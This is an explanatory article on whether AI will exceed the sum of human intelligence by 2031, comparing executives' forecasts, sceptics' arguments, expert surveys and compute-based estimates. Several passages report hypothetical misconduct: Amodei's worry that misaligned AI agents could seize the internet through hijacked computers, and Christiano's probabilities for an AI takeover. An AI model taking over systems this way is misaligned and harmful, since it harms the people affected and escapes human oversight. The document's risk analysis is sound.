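Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described the same feedback loop for most of the year. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei* introduces an interview with his view that "a country of geniuses in a data center" is just a few years away. That many experts would not necessarily exceed the sum of human intelligence.

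By September, Amodei believed that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He also worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. AI could carry out such an attack long before it surpassed humanity at everything else.

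Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is more cautious about dates. As quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), it distinguishes the everyday use of AI in research from "full RSI", in which AI models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but "may be capable of it in the near future". He gives no year or probability.

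Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. But Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the singularity has no agreed threshold or date. Altman was more specific in October 2025, when he said, according to the Irish Examiner, that OpenAI had an internal goal to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might miss it.

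The forecast from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is older still. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. This is the most modest of the forecasts, since AGI only has to match one person.

These men sell AI, and predicting that it will soon be immensely powerful helps them raise money. Their recent forecasts have still been more accurate than this incentive suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. If Amodei's January forecast slipped by the same proportion, AI would begin building its successors between 2027 and 2032. That proportion may not apply, because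 full automation is a much bigger step than anything Todd could score.

### Different claims behind similar headlines

Headline writers tend to merge these forecasts into a single claim that AI will soon surpass humans. The subheading of Wells's article, for example, reads "AI will probably kill most of us". Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely way for most of his audience to die, but the most likely of many causes can still be improbable. He gave even odds to a takeover at full speed, and thought it only reasonably likely that many people would die if one happened.

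| Forecaster | What is forecast | By when | Probability | How it differs from exceeding the sum of human intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers replace the best human ones | During 2027 | "Likely", without a deliberate slowdown | Covers one profession |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Before 2028 | 35% to 65%, without a deliberate slowdown | Compares AI with individual experts, not everyone together |
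| Christiano | Superintelligence that people could hardly compete with or control | November 2027 | About 1 in 3, if developers do not slow down | Close in effect, but about ability and power, not a total |
| Christiano | AI takeover | November 2027; November 2029 | About 10%; about 50% at full speed | About who is in control |
| Amodei | AI builds its successors without people | "Near future" | None given | A way of making progress, not a level of intelligence |
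| Hinton | Superintelligence closer than he had believed | No date | None given | Could fall short of everyone combined |
| Altman | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None; a company goal | Covers one profession |
| Hassabis | AGI | About 2030 | None given | Roughly equal to one person |

None of them forecasts exactly what Musk does. The AI Futures Project's second forecast is closest to his nearer milestone, AI smarter than any one person, which in January he expected by the end of 2027 at the latest. Going from that to AI smarter than all of humanity would depend partly on how many copies of it companies could run.

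### Robots, rockets and reasons to slow down

These forecasts don't depend on humanoid robots or data centres in orbit. AI research happens on computers, so AI could automate it in existing buildings. Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it. If Optimus and Starship both failed, Musk would have to give up most of his forecasts for robots and the economy, but the case for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would hardly change.

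Several of these forecasters also want to delay superhuman AI because they expect it soon. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher with human goals. Christiano is concerned partly about theft, because if a company's secrets leaked, whoever had them could carry on, and slowing down would become much harder. He said of the companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

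Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He proposes instead that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, which would slow the feedback loop directly. Lifland estimates that this would delay the superhuman researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for now. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. On Lifland's figures, the 14-day wait would gain two to four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout, and the postponement would gain only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

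Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, want AI companies to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. Under their proposal, developers could raise the limits as safety measures improve. If companies agreed soon, the limits could prevent what Musk predicts.

Musk is not wholly opposed to slowing AI down. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, although in July Musk had said that people probably should not press a stop button even if one existed. The larger difference is that the AI Futures Project's dates and most of Christiano's figures assume that nobody deliberately holds AI back, while Musk attaches no such condition to 2031. If governments slowed AI and it had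 not overtaken humanity by then, his forecast would be wrong, while those conditional forecasts would remain untested.

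## Forecasters who expect slower change

Some people who take AI seriously do not expect it to overtake humanity by 2031. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes one such position, which Williams calls "responsible AI scepticism". People who hold it accept that AI is improving quickly and that machines could in principle do anything a brain can. But they doubt that AI will take over its own development within a few years, outperform everyone at nearly everything, and transform the world soon afterwards.

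Some forecasters think AI will stall unless researchers find new methods. Others expect it to keep improving but think businesses will take decades to make full use of it. A few reject the idea that intelligence is a quantity AI could have more of. These arguments are independent and cast doubt on different parts of Musk's forecast.

### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks that recognise images, left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to build a different kind of AI at his own company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT a dead end. These models learn largely by predicting the next word in a text.

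LeCun said in Seoul in October that this works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do a job without training for it. He wants AI to learn a *world model*, an internal picture of physics and cause and effect that lets it predict what its actions will do. His remarks appear in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of the event.

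By late November LeCun was arguing that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He has for years compared the data that children and language models receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the total is roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much data as all the text used to train a large model.

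But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a person sees changes little from one moment to the next, while a page of a textbook may condense years of work. Children born blind receive far less data and still learn to talk and reason. Developers also no longer train the leading models on text alone. They add images and have the models practise on problems with checkable answers, so even if LeCun is right about text, he could be wrong about the date.

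LeCun's examples of cars and robots count more against Musk's robot forecast than against his AI forecast. LeCun also has a product to promote, like the executives he disagrees with. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun called Dario Amodei "deluded".

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in a July lecture to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check (Narayanan, 2026). Creativity is hard to check, and he suspects that people have an advantage in it because they improve their understanding of a problem while they work on it. For example, someone who sleeps on a problem may find it easier the next day, which he says today's AI cannot do. He presented this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

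Narayanan also doubts that self-improvement would close the gap. If a company announced that its AI had built a successor, the AI might only have tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked, which older software could already do. Replacing the creativity of the world's hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would be a much greater achievement. But he accepts that self-improvement could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because those qualities are easy to measure.

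The philosopher Toby Ord questions how far such a feedback loop could accelerate. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he shows that progress can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first generation took six months and each later one took two-thirds as long as the one before, an endless series of generations would fit into 18 months. If no generation could take less than two months, this could not happen, but companies could still produce about 26 generations in five years. Ord's result therefore counts more strongly against the most extreme scenarios than against Musk's forecast.

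### Doubts that 2026 has overtaken

Some doubts about language models have already proved wrong. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls thinking in 2025 that the models were not good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. By August he had dropped this objection because they were solving important open problems in mathematics. He had also thought they could not compete with the best human forecasters, but AI systems later held five of the top ten places in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

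The same results came sooner than many experts expected. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carried a $1 million prize. They gave it a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or about 4% a year if spread evenly. AI solved one of the problems within a year, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

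Williams notes that in 2022, superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

The Riemann proof also weakens part of Narayanan's July argument, his claim that AI seemed "nowhere close" to the surprising connections behind great discoveries. He allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics, but this is a large one, since the Riemann hypothesis is among the most famous problems in the subject. The result still fits his view that AI advances fastest where checking is easy, because a computer can check a proof. LeCun had already exempted mathematics from his criticism.

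### The "normal technology" argument

Narayanan's main argument is that people will adopt and control AI much as they did electricity and the internet. He and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in this sense, and do not mean that it will have little effect. The argument does not depend on AI progress stalling, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers not to join their side just because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them.

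They expect the delays to come after a new method is invented. Companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn what the products are good for, and organisations have to rearrange their work. In medicine and law, much of the necessary knowledge is not written down anywhere an AI could read it. Regulators forbid some uses, often for good reasons. Narayanan thinks existing models could transform the economy once people remove these obstacles, but he expects that to take a couple of decades.

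Narayanan's best evidence concerns reliability. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed every time at 70% of the tasks, so a company could safely give it those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, and be nearly useless for unsupervised work. Standard tests do not distinguish between the two. Narayanan's team measured whether agents were consistent, coped with small changes in their surroundings, could tell when they had failed, and failed in ways that people could repair. Over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

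In programming, where AI has spread fastest, other work can limit the gains. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is finding out what customers need, planning, testing and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the same engineers could produce at most 50% more. He also recalls that Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but their number has grown since then.

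These are good reasons to doubt that the economy will double by 2031, but they have little bearing on whether AI will be smarter than people by then. A system in a laboratory could surpass everyone before any hospital was allowed to use it. AI companies also face fewer of these obstacles than most companies, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready.

A sufficiently capable AI could also do some of the adapting itself, such as by connecting itself to a company's old software or learning unwritten rules by watching employees. It could not easily shorten a clinical trial, which Narayanan says often takes 10 to 15 years. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, attributes much of the essay's popularity to people wishing it were true, which may be right but does not rebut the evidence on reliability.

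Narayanan says his framework applies "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the historical pattern. He was still comparing AI with past technologies in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). He therefore disagrees with the AI Futures Project mainly about whether such a break is coming, and evidence about how slowly factories adopted electric motors cannot settle that question.

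### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The claim that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence depends on intelligence being something that can be added up and compared, like weight. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang attacked this assumption in 2021 in *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*. He imagines a person with an IQ of 300 who works out how to raise someone's IQ to 350, and so on. He uses IQ because believers in an intelligence explosion assume that a single number can capture intelligence, but he sees no reason to think that intelligence works this way.

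Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, objects to comparing AI with a mind. *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) presents his view that AI is a *social technology*, like a market or a bureaucracy. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, losing some detail, and a language model does something similar with what people have written. On this view, asking whether AI is smarter than humanity is like asking whether the stock market is smarter than investors.

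Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such metaphors misdirect public concern and derail lawmaking. The article followed a United Nations speech in which President Trump proposed renaming AI "super intelligence".

Narayanan adds that more intelligence does not always help. The weather is chaotic, so no mind could forecast it precisely a year ahead, and he thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits. He also argues that what people can do usually depends more on their learning and tools than on their biology. To a visitor from the ancient world we would seem superintelligent, although our brains are no better. AI is another such tool, so he thinks the fair comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI.

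These objections are strongest while AI is better than people at some things and worse at others. If it can prove the Riemann hypothesis but cannot reliably run a shop, whether it is smarter than people depends on how much each ability counts. But if AI beat the best people at every task, how much each one counts would no longer matter, just as an athlete who won every Olympic event would clearly be the best even though nobody can add up athletic ability.

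Such a lead would also weaken Narayanan's hope for people with AI tools, because a person working with an AI does better than the AI alone only if the person contributes something. In chess, a person helping the program Stockfish now contributes almost nothing. Farrell's comparison to a bureaucracy is not entirely reassuring either, since people can lose control of a bureaucracy even though it has no mind.

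### What surveys and panels forecast

Individual critics and enthusiasts may be unrepresentative, so surveys of larger groups are useful. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May.

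The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms "the 90th percentile professional human employee" in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050.

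Given this condition, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 20% chance by 2039. The chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. Multiplying medians this way is rough, but it puts the chance by 2031 well below 20%.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports much earlier dates from Metaculus, where anyone can submit a forecast. In February 2026, its users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. The system must pass a long conversation in which judges try to identify it as an AI, answer exam questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car.

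In a large 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in its 2022 survey.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Milestone | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | June to August 2022 | 738 researchers in total | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | Not compared here |
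| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 researchers in total | Same | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Some of the same 2,778 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| Metaculus, reported by 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | Nearly 2,000 responses | One system passes four tests | 2033 | 25% by 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | At least 264, including superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile employees at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065, on the same condition |
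| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Included in the 264 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% chance before 2100 |

None of these groups forecast when AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence. Their milestones are mostly closer to AI that matches one very capable person, but their medians still fall after 2031. Metaculus users had the shortest timelines, but even their median was once 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours.

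The LEAP experts may be too cautious. They also forecast AI's *time horizon*, the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert expected the horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured it at 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, about double the figure when the survey opened.

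The panel has raised its expectations slowly. The institute asked how AI in 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This wave and the Metaculus figures predate the Riemann proof and METR's report on Anthropic, so the same people might well give earlier dates now.

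### How wording changes the date

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when it would be feasible for machines to do every task, and others when it would be feasible for machines to do every occupation. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. These answers are inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption cannot explain the difference, since both questions were about feasibility. Perhaps people asked about occupations picture a surgeon or a teacher and find it harder to imagine a machine replacing them. Whatever the reason, many researchers evidently do not have a settled date in mind.

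The survey's result also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each researcher gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts must fit a curve to each researcher's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

LEAP had a different problem in 2025, when its survey included a question about scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The question asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. In an example from a comment on *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, one person is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, and another is 99% sure. Both should answer 30%, so their answers don't show how confident they are. The institute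 corrected its report, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Its 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that most panelists will agree AGI exists. But a footnote defines the milestone differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but covering the vast majority of tasks overall is easier than covering 90% of the tasks in every occupation. An AI that outperformed everyone at most office work but did badly at one profession could meet the footnote's definition and fail the main one.

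## What "the sum of all human intelligence" could mean

Whether Musk's forecast comes true depends on what he means by "the sum of all human intelligence". He could mean that AI chips will do more processing than all human brains, or that AI will do more intellectual work than humanity. He could also mean that AI will beat the best person at every task, or that it will outperform people working together in companies, universities and governments. Any of these could happen without the others.

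### Why scores do not add up

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known formal definition of machine intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be anything from noughts and crosses to running a farm, as long as a computer program could simulate it and award points. An agent's score is

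Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum runs over all environments. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. If the average person scored 0.01, the scores of 8.3 billion people would total 83 million, which no AI could exceed. Adding up exam scores has the same problem. Two students who can each solve six of ten problems can't solve twelve between them. Together they can solve between six and ten, depending on how many problems both can solve.

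Legg and Hutter's definition allows a group to be an agent with its own score, so in principle one could compare AI with humanity acting together. But nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces an environment. Processing speed and hours of work are tempting substitutes because they are much easier to measure and can be added together.

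### More processing than all human brains

Advanced Television's version of the forecast, in which "AI compute" overtakes human intelligence, best fits a comparison of processing power. That comparison requires an estimate of how much computing power it takes to match a brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and gave his estimate in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) per second.

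Carlsmith relied most on the signals that pass between brain cells. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between cells, and each receives a signal every one to ten seconds on average. A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

He checked this range in two other ways. He scaled up computer models of parts of the brain, such as the retina, to the whole brain, and he calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, since erasing information always uses some energy. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match a brain "given the right software", and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He is not a neuroscientist, and he warned that his choice of experts may have favoured low estimates.

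If each brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, 8.3 billion brains perform 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, also performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. Matching that total would therefore take about 8.3 billion *H100-equivalents*, meaning 8.3 billion H100s or any mix of chips with the same total speed.

Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. Using 16 million, the ratio R of human to AI processing is about 520. Since log2(520) is about 9, AI compute would have to double about nine times to match human processing. The wait is therefore about nine times the *doubling time*, the time AI compute takes to double.

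Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, nine doublings from the end of 2025 would take 5.2 years and end in March 2031, about two months before Musk's deadline.

However, growth has slowed since the early part of that period. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total cannot grow faster than sales for long, so 2.5-fold is the better guide to the next few years. At that rate, the total doubles every nine months and the date moves to late 2032.

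Musk's own figure for growth in AI chip production is much lower, at 40% to 50% a year (IANS, *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch*, 2026). If total compute grew at that rate, it would not match humanity until the 2040s.

| Growth of AI compute | Doubling time | Date if a brain needs 10^13 FLOP/s | If it needs 10^15 | If it needs 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year, the average since 2022 | 7 months | Mid-2027 | Early 2031 | Early 2035 |
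| 2.5-fold a year, the growth in sales since 2024 | 9 months | Late 2027 | Late 2032 | Late 2037 |
| 50% a year, Musk's higher figure | 21 months | Early 2030 | Mid-2041 | 2052 |
| 40% a year, Musk's lower figure | 25 months | Late 2030 | Mid-2044 | 2058 |

The table's dates for Musk's figures are somewhat too late because it applies his rates to the total, while he was talking about production. Chips sold in 2025 made up about two-thirds of all those sold so far, so the total would keep growing faster than production for some years. Allowing for this makes the central dates earlier, between 2039 and 2041, but still at least eight years after his deadline.

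Musk may have been counting chips without allowing for their increasing speed. Total computing power can grow much faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that their total computing power doubled. If the number of chips grew by 45% a year and each year's chips were 1.7 times as fast as the last, computing power would grow 2.5-fold. If Musk was counting chips, his figure might be compatible with Epoch AI's, but it would be the wrong one to use for this forecast.

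The biggest uncertainty is still how much computing power it takes to match a brain. Carlsmith's range runs from a hundredth of his central estimate to 100 times it. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of nine months, the date could move by about five years either way. If matching a brain took 10^21 FLOP/s, the date would be in the late 2040s even at that pace.

Other uncertainties are small by comparison. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts H100-equivalents by 8-bit operations, which an H100 can perform about twice as fast as operations on longer numbers, so the wait might be one doubling shorter. But chips rarely reach their advertised speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model to 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of it. This shortfall cancels most of the gain.

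If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, AI compute would equal roughly a quarter of the computing power of all human brains by May 2031, using Carlsmith's central estimate. It would equal all of it if a brain needed less than about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is well within his range. So if growth continues, the forecast is plausible on this reading but a little less likely than not. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the power supply for AI computing will grow only about twelvefold by 2031, so chips would have to become about 40 times more efficient to provide the rest of the growth.

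### Why enough processing would not be enough

A computer can match a brain's processing power long before anyone knows how to program it to think. Carlsmith noted that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, which equals 400 brains by his central estimate, but nobody had software that could make it do the work of even one person. Carlsmith also assumed that a computer would have enough memory and could move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. Real computers often can't move data that quickly.

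Much of the world's AI compute also isn't used for the most capable AI. According to median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five leading developers had about 6 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025, well under half of those running worldwide. Many of the others are used to select adverts and videos to show people. A count of chips includes them all, just as a count of brains includes sleeping people's brains and the parts that control breathing.

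The comparison would also give a very different result if it started from something computers are good at. If everyone on Earth did one multiplication every ten seconds, humanity would manage less than a billion a second, and one H100 can do about a million times more. By that measure, computers overtook us decades ago. Carlsmith's method is much fairer to people because it starts from the brain and estimates how much processing would be enough for a computer to imitate it. But a better-designed AI might need far less, so AI could surpass people at every task while its total processing was still far below that of all human brains.

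### More intellectual work than humanity

Musk made a comparison of this kind for robots at the G20 meeting. According to IANS, he said that a billion humanoids would be "more productive than all humans combined". For AI, one could count the hours worked by software agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without someone directing each one.

The AI chips that companies ship through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on the most capable models, according to an estimate described by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Agents don't sleep, so they could work as many hours a week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. On cheaper models, the same chips could run almost 2 billion agents, which would work as many hours as about 8 billion employees. About 3.6 billion people have jobs. Measured in hours, AI running on cheaper models could do more work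 than humanity by the end of 2027, if there were enough demand for it.

The most capable models could follow a few years later. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents had grown almost twice as fast as raw compute, which grew 2.6-fold. How much work agents can do depends heavily on how quickly chips can read their memory, not just on processing speed. Even if the capacity to run agents grew only 2.6-fold a year after 2027, agents on the most capable models would match the hours of all 3.6 billion workers between late 2029 and mid-2031. Larger models would delay this, because each agent would use more of a chip.

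Another possible measure is the amount of text produced. Language models produce text in *tokens*, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's latest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI processing power at the end of 2025, could run a large open model to produce between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for every person on Earth. The range is wide because models work more slowly when handling long documents. A person speaks very roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 650,000 tokens a month. AI may already be able to produce more words than humanity speaks, but the amount it produced would mostly reflect how much people asked it to write.

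Some forecasters multiply the number of AI copies by their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected a leading company to be able to run about a million superintelligent AIs by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Although each AI is superintelligent, together they would match the thinking of only 50 million people by this measure, less than 1% of humanity. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei's similar idea of "millions of instances" working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Five million instances at the highest speed would equal only 500 million people.

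Multiplying the number of copies by their speed also hides the fact that only speed helps when each step of reasoning depends on the one before. One AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could finish a year of such reasoning in about a week, while 50 AIs thinking at human speed would still need about a year.

Measuring AI's share by money leads to the opposite conclusion from measuring it by hours. At their autumn rates, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annual revenue of about $105 billion, or about 0.1% of the world economy, according to figures in Stewart's article. But revenue understates the work that AI does, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year. If a company charges a few pence for an AI to write a contract, its revenue rises by only that amount, however much a lawyer would have charged.

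A better test would be to take a random sample of the year's new software, research, legal documents and other finished work, and ask experts how much of its value came from AI. The experts would often disagree, especially when a person had the idea and an AI did most of the rest. But the test would at least not count text that nobody needed.

AI could exceed the human total on this measure without surpassing a single human expert. Billions of competent agents might answer most of the world's emails and write most of its code while people still made all the important discoveries. The total would also be a poor measure of how AI compares with institutions, since agents could do more work than a government's staff without governing better.

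### Better than the best person at every task

To test whether AI beats the best person at every task, someone would have to list the tasks, find the best person at each, and have judges compare the results without knowing which came from AI. Musk makes a separate forecast for robots, so the list could leave out physical work. But it would still have to include negotiating, teaching and managing people, where the judges might not agree on who was best. Some tasks also take too long to test this way. A historian might spend ten years on a book, and even if an AI wrote one in a day, readers might need years to decide which was better.

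This standard is demanding because AI fails it by losing at any one task. AI helped produce the Riemann proof, which no mathematician had managed in over 160 years. In the same month, Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

Legg and Hutter's formula sets a looser standard because it is a weighted average. An AI could score higher than every person and still do worse than people at thousands of tasks, if those tasks had little weight. Under the stricter standard, the forecast could fail because of one task that few people care about.

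An AI that surpassed every human expert would not necessarily do more than humanity as a whole. Stockfish can beat any human chess player while running on a phone, but the phone has far less processing power than all the world's players combined and gets through far fewer games than they do. Similarly, a company might build a machine that surpassed every expert but cost so much to run that the company could afford only a few copies.

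The best individual is also the wrong benchmark for some jobs. Nobody can design an airliner alone, so an AI that did it better than any one person could might still produce a very bad airliner.

### Better than people working together

Musk's wording at Davos fits a comparison between AI and people working together, and psychologists have studied whether a group has an intelligence of its own. For *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at the others, and in the first of two studies a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in their results.

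That factor correlated only weakly with the members' own intelligence, about 0.15 for their average score and 0.19 for the highest. It correlated somewhat more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups also did better when they shared the talking more equally. If this is right, you can't predict how well a team will do just by adding up its members' test scores.

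Other researchers have challenged the finding. *Smart groups of smart people* (Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, 2017) tested 312 people and found that individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and argued that the evidence for a general group factor was weak. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), which combined 22 samples totalling more than 5,000 people. They again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

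The dispute is about what makes one group perform better than another, and neither side found that a group's intelligence is the sum of its members'. Even if Bates and Gupta are right that a group does well because its members are clever on average, doubling its size would not double its score. The effect of extra people also depends on the task. Ten people can carry more boxes than one, but a group solving a riddle may do only as well as its best member, and climbers roped together go at the pace of the slowest.

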